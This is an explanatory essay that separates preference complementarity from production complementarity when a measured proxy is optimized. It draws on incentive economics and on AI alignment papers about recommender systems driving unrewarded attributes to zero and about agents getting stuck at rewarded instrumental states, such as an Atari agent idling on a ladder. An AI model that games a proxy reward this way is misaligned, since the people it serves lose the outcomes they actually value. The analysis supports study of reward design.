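# Complementarity in human preferences and complementarity in production when a proxy is optimized

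## Two meanings of complementarity between measured and unmeasured goods

In economics, two goods can be called complements for two different reasons. People may want them together, as they want a knife's blade with its handle, or making one may also produce the other, as raising cattle for beef also yields hides. The difference matters when someone rewards a good that is easy to measure and leaves out one that is hard to measure, as schools do with test scores, firms with sales figures, and developers of AI systems with whatever reward they can compute. Calling the two goods complements can be a warning if it means that people want them together, or a reassurance if it means that producing one also produces the other.

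### Paying a teacher for test scores

A standard example comes from the economics of incentives for jobs with several tasks. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would drill the narrow skills that standardized tests cover and neglect untested ones such as curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom reduced the dispute to two goods: basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking skills, which they assumed no test could.

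Basic skills are the *measured good*, or x, which people value and the pay scheme records and rewards. Higher-order thinking is the *unmeasured good*, or y, which people also value but the scheme leaves out. The test score is the *proxy*, the quantity the school tells the teacher to increase in place of everything the school cares about. A proxy can rise even when the good it is supposed to record does not, as happens when a teacher cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was found in 1989 to have given her geography pupils answers to the statewide basic-skills test. Complementarity concerns what happens to pupils' higher-order thinking when the teacher is honest and their scores reflect real basic skills.

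Judging the outcome requires a *welfare function*, W, which rates how good each combination of x and y is for the people concerned, here mainly the pupils. W covers every combination, including ones that no school could deliver. The school's *feasible set* contains all the combinations of basic skills and thinking that it could deliver with its staff, hours and teaching methods. The *frontier* is the outer edge of that set, where the school cannot raise one good without reducing the other.

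CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a unit of an economics textbook, illustrates the frontier with Karim, a worker who earns €30 an hour and values both free time and consumption. On the frontier, each extra hour off costs him €30 of consumption. He would be inside it if he had 18 hours of free time and spent only €70, since his six hours of work would pay for €180. From there he could have more of one good without giving up any of the other, as could a badly run school. CORE Econ distinguishes the trade-off Karim is willing to make, which depends on W, from the one he is constrained to make, which depends on the frontier.

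The trade-off between two goods can change a good deal along the frontier. *Production of More Than One Product*, a chapter of an agricultural economics textbook, describes a farmer dividing ten units of input between corn and soybeans. With all ten on corn, the farmer gets 136 bushels. Moving the first unit to soybeans reduces the corn harvest by one bushel and adds ten bushels of soybeans. Moving the last unit reduces the corn harvest by 45 bushels and adds only one bushel of soybeans. A school might find something similar when it replaces drill lessons with discussion, with marks barely falling after the first replacement but falling sharply when the last drill lesson of the week is replaced.

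### The two claims in plain words

*Preference complementarity* means that people value the goods jointly, so plenty of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. In the classroom, this would mean that high scores are worth little without thinking skills. A pupil who can spell and do long division but cannot tell which calculation a problem calls for or whether an argument holds up has got rather little out of school, and more long division will not fix that.

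*Production complementarity* means that producing more of the measured good also produces more of the unmeasured one. In education, this would mean that teaching basic skills also builds thinking skills. That is somewhat plausible, because understanding even a simple written passage takes inference, and a child who knows the times tables can give more attention to the rest of a problem that uses them.

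Alfred Marshall made much the same distinction in *Principles of Economics* in 1890. He used "joint demand" for things with a "common destination", such as the malt and hops that go into ale, and "joint supply" for things with a "common origin", such as beef and hides or wheat and straw. Malt and hops are not production complements in the sense used here, even though both are used to produce ale, because making malt yields no hops. The ale corresponds to W, since it is what people get from having the two together.

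Whether basic skills build thinking is an empirical question about pupils and lessons, and the plausible answer, that they do, can be wrong. Agarwal (2019), in *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy*, gave middle-school and college students quizzes with fact questions, higher-order questions or a mixture. Quizzing generally improved later test performance compared with rereading or no quizzes, but only the higher-order and mixed quizzes improved performance on the higher-order test. Quizzes are only a small part of teaching, so the result doesn't show what years of solid grounding in facts might do for thinking, but it is a reason not to take the benefit for granted.

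### Why one usually raises the danger and the other lowers it

Suppose the teacher responds to the new pay scheme by replacing some discussion with drill, so basic skills go up and thinking goes down. The harm depends on how well the extra basic skills make up for the lost thinking. If the school valued the two separately, the gain in basic skills would offset some of the loss. Under preference complementarity, the gain offsets less and less as thinking becomes scarce.

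Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme version in which a homeowner hires a contractor. Finishing on time is easy to measure, while courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are not. They assume that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor ignores the unmeasured side, and that attention given to one side is unavailable for the other. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all of the contractor's attention to punctuality, which makes the job worthless to the homeowner.

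Production complementarity affects whether thinking falls in the first place, and by how much. If drill builds some thinking, then when the teacher drills more, thinking falls less or even rises, which is good however people value the two. Thinking can still fall, though, because an hour of drill may build a little thinking while replacing an hour of discussion that would have built more.

The word "usually" is needed because joint valuation can also favor the reward. If a class debates brilliantly but can barely read, it lacks the measured good, and people who value the two goods jointly will especially want better reading. And if better basic skills also improve thinking, the two gains together can be worth more than the sum of what each would be worth alone. Preference complementarity makes an imbalance less desirable, but it doesn't determine whether the reward will create an imbalance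 or correct one.

Harm does not require preference complementarity either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for the first two. Overall utility is the sum of the four, so a point of revenue makes up for a lost point of diversity. Even so, when the system optimizes the rewarded pair, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The fall results from the limits on what the system can produce (the feasible set), not from how the four goods are valued together. Users have finite attention and the interface has finite space, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that increasing any attribute uses up some of this capacity, so cutting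 an unrewarded attribute makes room for a rewarded one.

Writers on AI safety often express the general worry by saying that human value is fragile. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea as follows. Someone takes an accurate description of human values, modifies it and optimizes the world for the modified version, and the resulting world is not valuable by the original standard. Whether value is fragile in this sense depends on both what people value and which worlds the optimizer can reach. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent controls two switches at a railroad junction, which gives four possible settings. The agent agrees with people about the value of three settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. If the track layout made the fourth setting impossible, the agent's mistaken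 values would do no harm, because it would choose the setting that people also prefer among the other three.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Preference complementarity concerns how people value outcomes, and production complementarity concerns which outcomes occur. Either can change while the other stays the same. If leather went out of fashion, raising cattle would still produce hides. If a new reading course doubled test scores without teaching any thinking, parents would want their children to think just as much as before.

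*Adverse Specialization* (MacDonald and Marx, 2001) analyzes jobs whose activities are "substitutable for the agent and complementary for the principal". The agent does the work, and the principal is the person it is for. The principal wants success in several activities together, while the agent is inclined to substitute one for another. The paper finds that the best pay scheme makes the agent see the activities as complements by reserving large rewards for success in more than one of them. Such a scheme is needed because the principal's preferences alone don't make the activities go together in the agent's work.

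All four combinations of the two properties turn up in ordinary life:

| | Making one yields the other | Making one does not yield the other |
|---|---|---|
| **People value them jointly** | Roast meat and gravy: the roasting produces the juices for the gravy, and diners want the two on one plate | Knife blades and handles: forging a blade produces no handle, and a blade without one is of little use |
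| **People value them separately** | Beef and hides: every animal supplies both, and a shoemaker's need for leather has nothing to do with dinner | Corn and soybeans grown for sale: they compete for the same inputs, and the farmer can count either as income |

A workshop that pays only for blades will get many blades and hardly any knives. Paying a farmer only for corn reduces the soybean crop, but the extra corn makes up for part of the loss. A rancher rewarded only for beef still produces hides, and a cook rewarded only for the roast still has the makings of gravy. Both sides in the dispute over teachers' pay could agree that pupils need basic skills and thinking together, which puts education in the top row, and still disagree about the column, which depends on whether the two are complements in production.

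Examples of complementarity in production are harder to find than one might expect. *Production of More Than One Product* treats beef and hides as joint products, which come in a fixed ratio of one hide per animal. It uses "complementary" more loosely, for products where producing one increases the output of the other. The usual example is a legume in a crop rotation, which increases the grain harvest in alternate years. The chapter doubts even this example, because over several years the farmer might harvest more in total by using chemical fertilizer instead of growing the legume, and it concludes that good farm examples are difficult to find. A claim that test scores and thinking are complementary in production therefore needs evidence.

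### Where the confusion comes from

Part of the problem is the vocabulary. In his entry on substitutes and complements in The New Palgrave (1987), a dictionary of economics, Peter Newman remarks that economists have "all too many ways" of defining the intuition that bacon and eggs are complements. Marshall calls malt and hops complementary because brewers want them together. In the agricultural textbook, two crops are complementary because growing one increases the output of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the word for teaching tasks when doing more of one lowers the teacher's own marginal cost of doing the other, which is closer to the textbook's sense than to Marshall's. All of these uses are legitimate, but a reader can easily mistake a conclusion about one for a conclusion about another.

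Suppose a school official argues that because basic skills and thinking skills are complements, improving basic skills is fine and the school can safely pay teachers for higher test scores. To show that the skills are complements, the official points out, correctly, that pupils get more out of each skill when they also have the other. This is preference complementarity, and it supports the conclusion only if we also assume that teachers who pursue higher scores will not reduce pupils' thinking skills in the process. The official has given no evidence for this assumption and may not have noticed that the argument needs it, because calling the skills "complements" seems to imply it.

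The missing premise can be false even for goods that nearly everyone wants together. Fryer and Holden (2013) ran a randomized experiment in fifty public schools, paying students, parents and teachers when students mastered mathematics objectives. Achievement in mathematics rose, and achievement in reading, which the scheme did not reward, fell. Two years after the payments ended, students with high initial test scores were still ahead in mathematics and no worse in reading. Those with low initial scores had no gain left in mathematics and were behind in reading. The effect of paying for one subject on achievement in the other does not depend on whether a child needs both, though parents might rightly say that a child does.

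If the official instead means production complementarity, the argument is stronger, but it still depends on basic-skills lessons teaching pupils at least as much thinking as the dropped lessons would have. If they teach less, someone must show that the gain in basic skills is worth the loss in thinking, which again depends on how people value the two.

The pessimist's argument has the same gap. Preference complementarity implies that paying for scores will ruin the school only if paying for them makes pupils worse at thinking. Showing that a high score is worth little to a pupil who cannot think does not show how teachers will respond to the payment or what pupils will learn.

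## Separating what people value from what can be produced

The official and the pessimist would both have found the gap sooner if they had first written down W and the feasible set separately. Every claim that two goods are complements is then about either W or the feasible set, and a claim that seems to be about both is probably two claims combined.

### Two sorting questions

A claim that x and y interact belongs in W if, with quantities fixed, having more x changes how much people would give up for y. Suppose a clinic rewards its doctors for the number of patients they see (x) and has no good way to measure the accuracy of their diagnoses (y). Fixing the quantities means asking the townspeople to value a finished combination of the two without considering how the clinic achieved it. If they would pay more for a given improvement in accuracy when the clinic sees forty patients a day than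 when it sees ten, the two goods interact in W.

People could give up either money or x itself. CORE Econ's *The rules of the game*, another unit of the textbook that described Karim, uses the term "marginal rate of substitution" for the trade-off a person is willing to make between two goods, here the number of appointments the townspeople would give up for a little more accuracy. The choice between money and x makes some difference, because people may give up x more readily when they have plenty of it, but either answer describes what they value.

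A claim is about the feasible set if it concerns whether making more x changes how much y there is, regardless of how much anyone values either. For example, doctors who see more patients might diagnose better because they get more practice, or worse because they are in a hurry. Someone who did not care whether the patients lived or died could find out which by checking records.

"A quick appointment is useless if the diagnosis is wrong" is therefore a claim about W, and "doctors who see many patients get better at diagnosis" is a claim about the feasible set. "Speed and accuracy go hand in hand at a good clinic" could be either, so the speaker has to explain which. Observing people's choices won't settle whether a claim is about W or the feasible set, because choices depend on both. For example, a household may bake all its own bread because it loves fresh bread or just because it owns a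 good oven.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

In the model behind the content-recommendation example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell separate what people value from what can be produced, which is good practice. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Utility, written U in their paper and W here, assigns a value to every such list, including lists nobody could bring about, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. A state is feasible if a separate cost function, C, is zero or less for that state and no attribute is below its own lower bound.

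The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The system starts from some initial state and changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, to bring the proxy as close as it can to its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how it gets there.

Their Theorem 1 is that if this process converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose the system has settled at a state where an omitted attribute, y, is still above its lower bound. Lowering y reduces C, which leaves room under the constraint to raise a rewarded attribute, x, and so increase the proxy. But then the proxy was not at its highest value, and the system would not have settled there.

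The fall in y follows from the proxy and the feasible set, not from W, so it happens whether people value the goods jointly, separately or hardly at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this fall need not be bad. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model, gives an example in which two goods compete for five units of a resource. Each unit of the resource makes one unit of either good, and the rewarded good is worth 2 per unit while the other is worth 1. Driving the unrewarded good to zero gives a utility of 10, the highest possible. Rewarding the less valuable good instead would give a utility of 5.

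Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the outcome must be bad. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and satisfy the cost constraint is *compact*, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes. Here, this means the set includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility down to any given level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

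In another of Neth's examples, utility W is x + y, the proxy is x, and the feasible combinations satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither good below zero. The best combination has about 3.32 of each good, for a utility of about 6.64. Maximizing x instead pushes y to zero and x to about 4.25, so utility is also about 4.25. Lowering the bound on y makes the result worse. If y can fall to −10, maximizing x raises x only to about 4.32, because 2^x cannot exceed 20, and utility drops to about −5.7.

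If W is still x + y but the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, giving up one unit of y allows exactly one more unit of x. Utility stays at 5 however far y falls, and compactness fails because the system can keep making this trade forever without lowering utility. Neth objects that compactness excludes any W with a lower bound. But W is the same in both examples, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from the feasible set.

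### Where the assumptions lie

The proof of Theorem 1 requires that lowering y frees capacity to raise x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee this by assuming that C is strictly increasing in every attribute. At the frontier, where C is zero, the system can then raise one attribute only by lowering another. The model therefore assumes, rather than proves, that the goods compete at the frontier.

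Cattle do not fit the assumption that the cost function rises strictly in both goods. Suppose a ranch can support 100 animals, each of which yields a fixed amount of beef and one hide. Throwing away hides does not let the ranch produce more beef, so the step from less y to more x fails, and a rancher who maximizes beef still ends up with 100 hides.

The assumption allows some by-products. If drill builds less thinking than the discussion it replaces, basic skills and thinking still trade off at the frontier, as the model requires. The model excludes only a frontier along which more x means more y after counting everything the teacher has stopped doing. The objection that real goods are often harder to separate than this applies to the assumed C and leaves the theorem's logic intact.

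Proposition 1 gives conditions that are sufficient for compactness. It uses a quantity that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*, which is the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute divided by the extra cost of that increase. One can think of it as the utility gained by spending a little more of the budget on that attribute. The proposition has three conditions:

- As an attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises, and it eventually approaches zero.
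- Utility and cost are both *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of terms and each term depends on one attribute only.
- The extra cost of any attribute never falls below some fixed positive amount.

Sensitivity can fall because people care less about additional units, which is a fact about W, or because additional units take more resources to make, which is a fact about the feasible set. Dividing the value of an additional unit by the resources it requires hides which of these is responsible. The claim that an attribute has "diminishing returns" is ambiguous in the same way.

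In the case that Proposition 1 covers, utility and cost are both additively separable, so the amount of ad revenue doesn't affect the extra utility from diversity or the extra cost of providing it, and vice versa. The two can still be imperfect substitutes. If the extra value of each attribute falls steeply as its amount grows, plenty of one may be a poor replacement for the other. People would then give up more revenue for a point of diversity when they had a lot of revenue, even though they would pay the same amount of money for it.

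### The content-recommendation example in numbers

In the recommendation system, utility is the sum of the four attributes, which makes them perfect substitutes in value. The constraint on production is that the squares of the attributes sum to at most 100. Zero is a natural lower bound for each attribute because a number's square increases with the number only above zero.

The best state has 5 points of each attribute, which uses the full budget of 100 (four squares of 25) and gives a utility of 20. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Maximizing their sum puts half the budget into each, so each gets √50, or about 7.07, and the other two attributes get nothing. Utility is then about 14.1. The table shows a system that starts with high diversity and well-being, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine, and moves along the frontier, with the two rewarded attributes kept equal to each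 other and the two unrewarded ones kept equal to each other.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility | Diversity lost per extra point of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 7 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | none left to lose |

The last column shows why utility rises and then falls. People always value a point of revenue as much as a point of diversity. At first the system gives up only a seventh of a point of diversity to gain a point of revenue, so utility rises. By the third row it gives up seven points, which lowers utility, but it keeps going because the proxy doesn't include diversity. Whether the reward does harm overall also depends on the starting point. If the system started at 3 points of everything, well inside the frontier, utility would rise from 12 to 14.1.

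Writing W and the feasible set separately makes it easy to change one without the other. Suppose the four numbers, rather than their squares, may add up to at most 20. The system still drives diversity and well-being to zero, but revenue and engagement now add up to 20, so no utility is lost. Now suppose instead that the limit still applies to the squares, but people value the attributes jointly, so that utility is four times the lowest of the four. The system goes through the same states as in the table, because W doesn't affect what it does, but utility now goes from 4 to 20, back to 4 and then to zero. Joint valuation makes the final loss much larger but doesn't cause it.

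Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider holding the omitted attributes fixed. This remedy restricts which states the system may reach but does not change W.

The shape of the feasible set can matter even when the proxy omits nothing. Cross and colleagues extend the model to proxies that include every attribute people value but trade them off at different rates than people do. They also drop the cost function and let the feasible set have any bounded shape. They prove that optimizing some such proxy will reduce people's utility to a given level or lower if and only if some point on the frontier has utility that low.

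Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant run by an AI agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals, and the frontier extends to a point with many meals and no satisfaction. Some proxy that increases with both goods has its maximum there. The ranch has no such point. Its frontier is the single combination with the most beef and the most hides, so any proxy that increases with both goods leads to that combination. They prove only that bad proxies exist and leave open how likely training is to produce one.

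### Means written into W as ends

The most common sorting error concerns a good that people want only because it helps to produce something else. Suppose a farmer who sells grain grows clover between harvests to enrich the soil. Clover and grain are complements in production, so the more grain he plans to grow, the more he will pay for clover seed. This can be mistaken for preference complementarity and lead someone to write a W in which clover and grain are jointly valuable.

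The phrase "with quantities fixed" prevents the mistake. If the farmer were guaranteed a fixed grain harvest this year and every year after, and would then give nothing for clover, clover does not belong in W. Its effect on grain belongs in the feasible set. Someone who puts clover in W will have to rewrite W when cheap fertilizer becomes available, even though the farmer's wants have not changed.

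*Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney's article on decision-making for oil and gas engineers, distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve fundamental ones. When a company builds a pipeline, following safety procedures leads to sound construction, which reduces accidents and therefore deaths. A company that scores each plan on both procedures and deaths counts the same benefit twice, and Keeney advises leaving means objectives out of the evaluation.

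Double counting may only bias a choice between a few pipeline plans, but it can do much more damage when a system optimizes the mistaken W. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. The reward is 0 in a common state, −1 in an "instrumental goal" state, and a large number, M, in a "terminal goal" state. In each period the system chooses whether to move or stay. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε, and leads to the instrumental goal. One more move leads to the terminal goal, from which the system returns to the common state.

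People want the highest average reward per period, which a system gets by always moving. If M is 100 and ε is 1/100, always moving yields about 0.97 per period. The worst a system can do is reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which yields −1 per period forever.

Now suppose the designers give the instrumental goal 5 points, a twentieth of M, because it leads to the terminal goal. Staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 points of proxy reward per period, while going around the loop yields only about 1.03. A system that maximizes the proxy therefore stays, and people get the worst possible result. The instrumental goal leads to the terminal goal only if the system moves on, and the designers rewarded staying more than moving on.

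The general result concerns proxies that mix a state's reward with its *value*. In this field, value means the reward a system can expect from that state onward, compared with the average, if it acts optimally. Value depends on which moves are possible as well as on what people want, so adding it to the reward makes W depend partly on production. Marklund and colleagues measure the degree of mixing by a number β, from just above 0 for a trace of value to 1 for value alone. They prove that for any β, however small, the system gets stuck at −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. For a β of 0.1, their proof requires M above 900 and ε below 1/30.

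"However small" holds only if M and ε are chosen to suit the β in question. In this example, a little mixing does no harm if the terminal goal is easy to revisit. Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: some states with high reward are hard to visit often, and some states with low reward but high value are easy to visit often.

Designers can make the error without writing down a reward. Many AI systems learn a reward from people's choices, and people choose with the future in mind. In the paper's opening example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common learning method assumes that people compare short stretches of behavior only by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also weigh what comes afterward, and the method learns from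 unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals value plus a constant. This corresponds to the largest possible β, at which the three-state system gets stuck under much milder conditions. With ε at 1/100, any M above about 1.01 is enough.

The theorem on slight mixing covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real learned rewards. They cite a case that looks similar from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

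Alice's assistant could avoid the error by asking her what she would eat if her health were the same either way. If she says ice cream, health belongs in W and the effect of vegetables on health belongs in the feasible set, so the assistant can look for a healthier ice cream. Many goods are both means and ends. Parents may want their children to think well partly because it helps with later exams and partly for its own sake. W should count thinking well only by how much they would still give up for it if the exam results were held fixed.

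## Testing whether people value the goods jointly

A claim can belong in W and still be false. For example, the clinic's managers may wrongly believe that townspeople value appointments and accuracy jointly. Testing that belief requires an exact definition of joint valuation, and two definitions that economists have used can give different results for the same person.

### Cross-partials and the elasticity of substitution

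The older definition uses the *cross-partial derivative* of W, which measures how much the welfare gained from a little more y changes as x rises. If it is positive, having more of one good makes the other more valuable, which sounds like joint valuation. For example, if W is xy, one more unit of y adds 3 to welfare when x is 3 and 4 when x is 4, so the cross-partial is 1.

Now suppose W is ln x + ln y, the sum of the natural logarithms. A little more y adds the same amount to W however much x there is, so the cross-partial is zero. But ln x + ln y is the logarithm of xy, and larger positive numbers have larger logarithms, so W ranks outcomes exactly as xy does. The function −1/(xy) also gives this ranking, and its cross-partial is negative. A positive cross-partial doesn't even rule out perfect substitutes. The function (x + y)² has a cross-partial of 2, yet it ranks outcomes just as x +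 y does, so a unit of x always makes up for the loss of a unit of y.

*Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* (Chambers and Echenique, 2006) traces this definition to Edgeworth and Pareto. Hicks, Allen, Samuelson and Stigler later rejected it because rescaling utility can change the sign of the cross-partial at any point. Chambers and Echenique consider that argument incomplete, since changing the sign at one point doesn't show that the definition has no consequences overall. They prove a stronger result about *supermodularity*, a version of the property that doesn't require derivatives. If someone always prefers more of each good and has finitely many combinations to choose from, some supermodular utility function fits that person's preferences.

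Four report cards show why, one for each combination of weak or strong basic skills and weak or strong thinking. We can give the card that is weak in both a utility of 0, the card that is strong only in thinking 1, and the card that is strong only in basic skills 2. The card that is strong in both only has to rank first, so we can give it any utility above 2, such as 10. Strong thinking then adds 1 for a pupil with weak basic skills and 8 for a pupil with strong ones. We can choose such numbers for any parent who prefers more of each skill, so no record of parents' choices among the cards could refute complementarity in this sense.

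The cross-partial is meaningful when the values of W do more than rank outcomes, for example when people choose between gambles. Suppose one coin toss yields either 1 unit of both goods or 4 units of both, and another always yields 1 unit of one good and 4 of the other. If people judge gambles by their average welfare, those with W = xy prefer the first toss, because its average welfare is 8.5 and the second's is 4, but those with W = ln x + ln y are indifferent.

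The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, depends only on the ranking. It is defined using the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of x that people would give up for a little more y. This rate equals the extra welfare from y divided by the extra welfare from x, and rescaling W multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. σ is the percentage change in the ratio of x to y divided by the accompanying percentage change in the marginal rate of substitution, comparing combinations that people regard as equally good. If x becomes 1% more plentiful relative to y and people will then give up 2% more x for a unit of y, σ is 1/2. σ is 1 for both xy and ln x + ln y.

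To judge what an optimizer has done, we mostly need to know which outcomes people prefer, so σ is the better measure. Preference complementarity then gets stronger as σ falls. Economists often reserve "complements" for goods with a σ below 1. This agrees with a definition based on prices, under which two goods are complements if a higher price for one reduces demand for the other. *On behavioral complementarity and its implications* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) shows that purchase data can refute the claim that two goods are complements in this sense. For a consumer with a fixed money income, the preferences that satisfy the price-based definition range from fixed proportions (σ = 0) to Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1).

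### The constant-elasticity welfare function

The simplest W for working with σ is the constant-elasticity function:

W = (a·x^p + (1 − a)·y^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of x. The exchange rate is (1 − a)/a times the ratio x/y raised to the power 1/σ. It has three landmark cases:

- **Perfect substitutes** (σ infinite, p = 1). W is a weighted sum, and the exchange rate never changes.
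- **Cobb-Douglas** (σ = 1, p approaching 0). W is x^a · y^(1−a), and doubling the ratio of x to y doubles the exchange rate.
- **Fixed proportions** (σ = 0, p approaching minus infinity). W is the smaller of x and y, and more of the larger one adds nothing.

The choice among them affects indices of national well-being. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) reviews these indices. The OECD's Better Life Index takes an arithmetic mean, so it treats its components as perfect substitutes. The UN's Human Development Index takes a geometric mean, which is the Cobb-Douglas case. A country that scores 0.5 on each of two indicators has the same arithmetic mean as a country that scores 1 and 0, but the second country's geometric mean is zero.

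A good is *essential* if welfare falls to its minimum without it, however much there is of the other good. In the constant-elasticity function, both goods are essential if σ is 1 or less, and neither is essential if σ is above 1. The table uses equal weights.

| σ | x that people would give up per unit of y, when x is four times y | Welfare when x = 100 and y = 0 | Highest possible welfare when y = 1 |
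|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 50 | No limit |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | No limit |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | No limit |
| 1/2 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | All the x they have beyond y | 0 | 1 |

The last column distinguishes between having no y and having too little. When σ is 1, having no y is ruinous, but enough x can make up for any smaller shortage. When σ is below 1, even a smaller shortage limits welfare, however much x there is.

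σ doesn't depend on the scale of W, but it does depend on how we measure x and y. Switching from hours to minutes makes no difference, whereas measuring both goods in logarithms makes them perfect substitutes under √(xy). da Silva Vieira and colleagues accordingly classify an index by how it combines the indicators *as normalized*. This is a small problem for hides, which anyone can count from zero. For thinking skills, the examiner partly chooses the zero and the spacing of marks, so a value of σ means little without the scale.

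### Asking people for trade-offs

One way to estimate σ is to ask people for their exchange rate between x and y at several ratios of x to y. Suppose the townspeople would give up one appointment for an extra point of accuracy when the clinic offers 20 appointments a day, and two when it offers 40 at the same accuracy. The ratio and the exchange rate have both doubled, so σ is 1. If they would give up four appointments instead of two, σ would be 1/2. In general, σ is the logarithm of the factor by which the ratio changes, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the exchange rate changes.

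Two answers will always fit some σ, so the interviewer needs at least a third to check that σ is constant. If the townspeople would give up ten appointments when they have 80, σ has fallen from 1 to about 0.43. Goods can replace each other quite well in the familiar range and badly outside that range, and an optimizer may well end up there.

Respondents' beliefs about production can also affect their answers. Someone who hears that a clinic sees 80 patients a day may assume that its doctors rush, disbelieve the stated accuracy and ask for more accuracy to be safe. The answer looks like preference complementarity but comes from a belief about the feasible set. A town with 80 appointments is also better off than one with 20, and people may care more about accuracy just because they are better off. Interviewers can avoid this second problem by comparing combinations that people regard as equally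 good.

Environmental economists have estimated σ on a large scale by comparing people with different incomes. In *contingent valuation* surveys, researchers ask people what they would pay for an improvement in something without a market price, such as air quality. Rich and poor people may breathe the same air, but the rich have more market goods, so their ratio of market goods to air quality is higher. If W has the constant-elasticity form, σ is 1 divided by the percentage rise in willingness to pay that goes with a 1% rise in income.

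Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 such studies. They found that willingness to pay rises by about 0.59% for each 1% rise in income, which implies a σ of about 1.70 (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.22). On this estimate, market goods and the services of nature are imperfect substitutes. The increase ranged from 0.43% for water purification and waste treatment (σ of about 2.3) to 0.87% for spiritual and religious values (σ of about 1.15).

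The surveys asked about changes from present conditions, so they cannot show that nature is inessential, which is what a σ of 1.70 means if taken literally. It would mean that people with enough market goods could live well without clean water or a stable climate. Where a study offered several sizes of change, Drupp and colleagues chose the smallest. That is sensible for valuing a small project, but the results are little guide to ecological collapse. The estimate also depends on what the analysis adjusts for. With hardly any adjustments, the response to income drops to 0.38 and σ rises to about 2.6.

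### Choice experiments and weak complementarity

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between described options, such as clinics that differ in appointments, accuracy and fees, and a statistician fits a W to the choices. The options must include lopsided ones, such as a clinic with many appointments and very poor accuracy, because people's choices among balanced options barely depend on σ. The fitted W must also allow σ to vary. The simplest models add up terms proportional to each attribute, so they treat the attributes as perfect substitutes whatever people choose.

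Adding a term for x times y allows for some interaction, but the sign of its coefficient is again the sign of a cross-partial. The scale of W in such a model comes from an assumption about how randomly people choose, so calculating exchange rates from the fitted W at several ratios of x to y is safer. Alternatively, the statistician can fit σ directly. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) does this for choices between two foods and for divisions of money between oneself and another person. When people can buy both goods, a 1% rise in the relative price of x lowers the ratio of x to y that they choose by σ%.

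Unmeasured goods seldom have prices. In the 1970s, the Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler proposed inferring the value of an unpriced good from demand for a market good. His method assumes *weak complementarity*, meaning that people who buy none of the market good do not care how much of the unpriced good there is. A family that never visits a lake, for instance, would not care whether it was clean.

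Suppose a trip to the lake costs the family €4. They would make 10 trips a year if trips were free, and one fewer for every extra euro, so they make 6. The most they would pay for those trips beyond their cost is €18, the area of the triangle between their demand line and the price. After a cleanup, they would make 14 trips if trips were free, so at €4 they make 10, and the triangle's area grows to €50. The cleanup is worth about €32 a year to them.

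This calculation attributes the whole value of clean water to trips, so it misses any concern for the lake that doesn't affect demand for trips, whether from people who don't visit or from visitors who also care for other reasons. It also requires a price at which the family would stop going; otherwise the triangle has no top. A more basic limitation is that the method assumes a form of preference complementarity, so it can't test whether people value the goods jointly. It can estimate what the unmeasured good is worth if the assumption holds, but a single cleanup isn't enough to estimate σ.

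### Are human values fragile?

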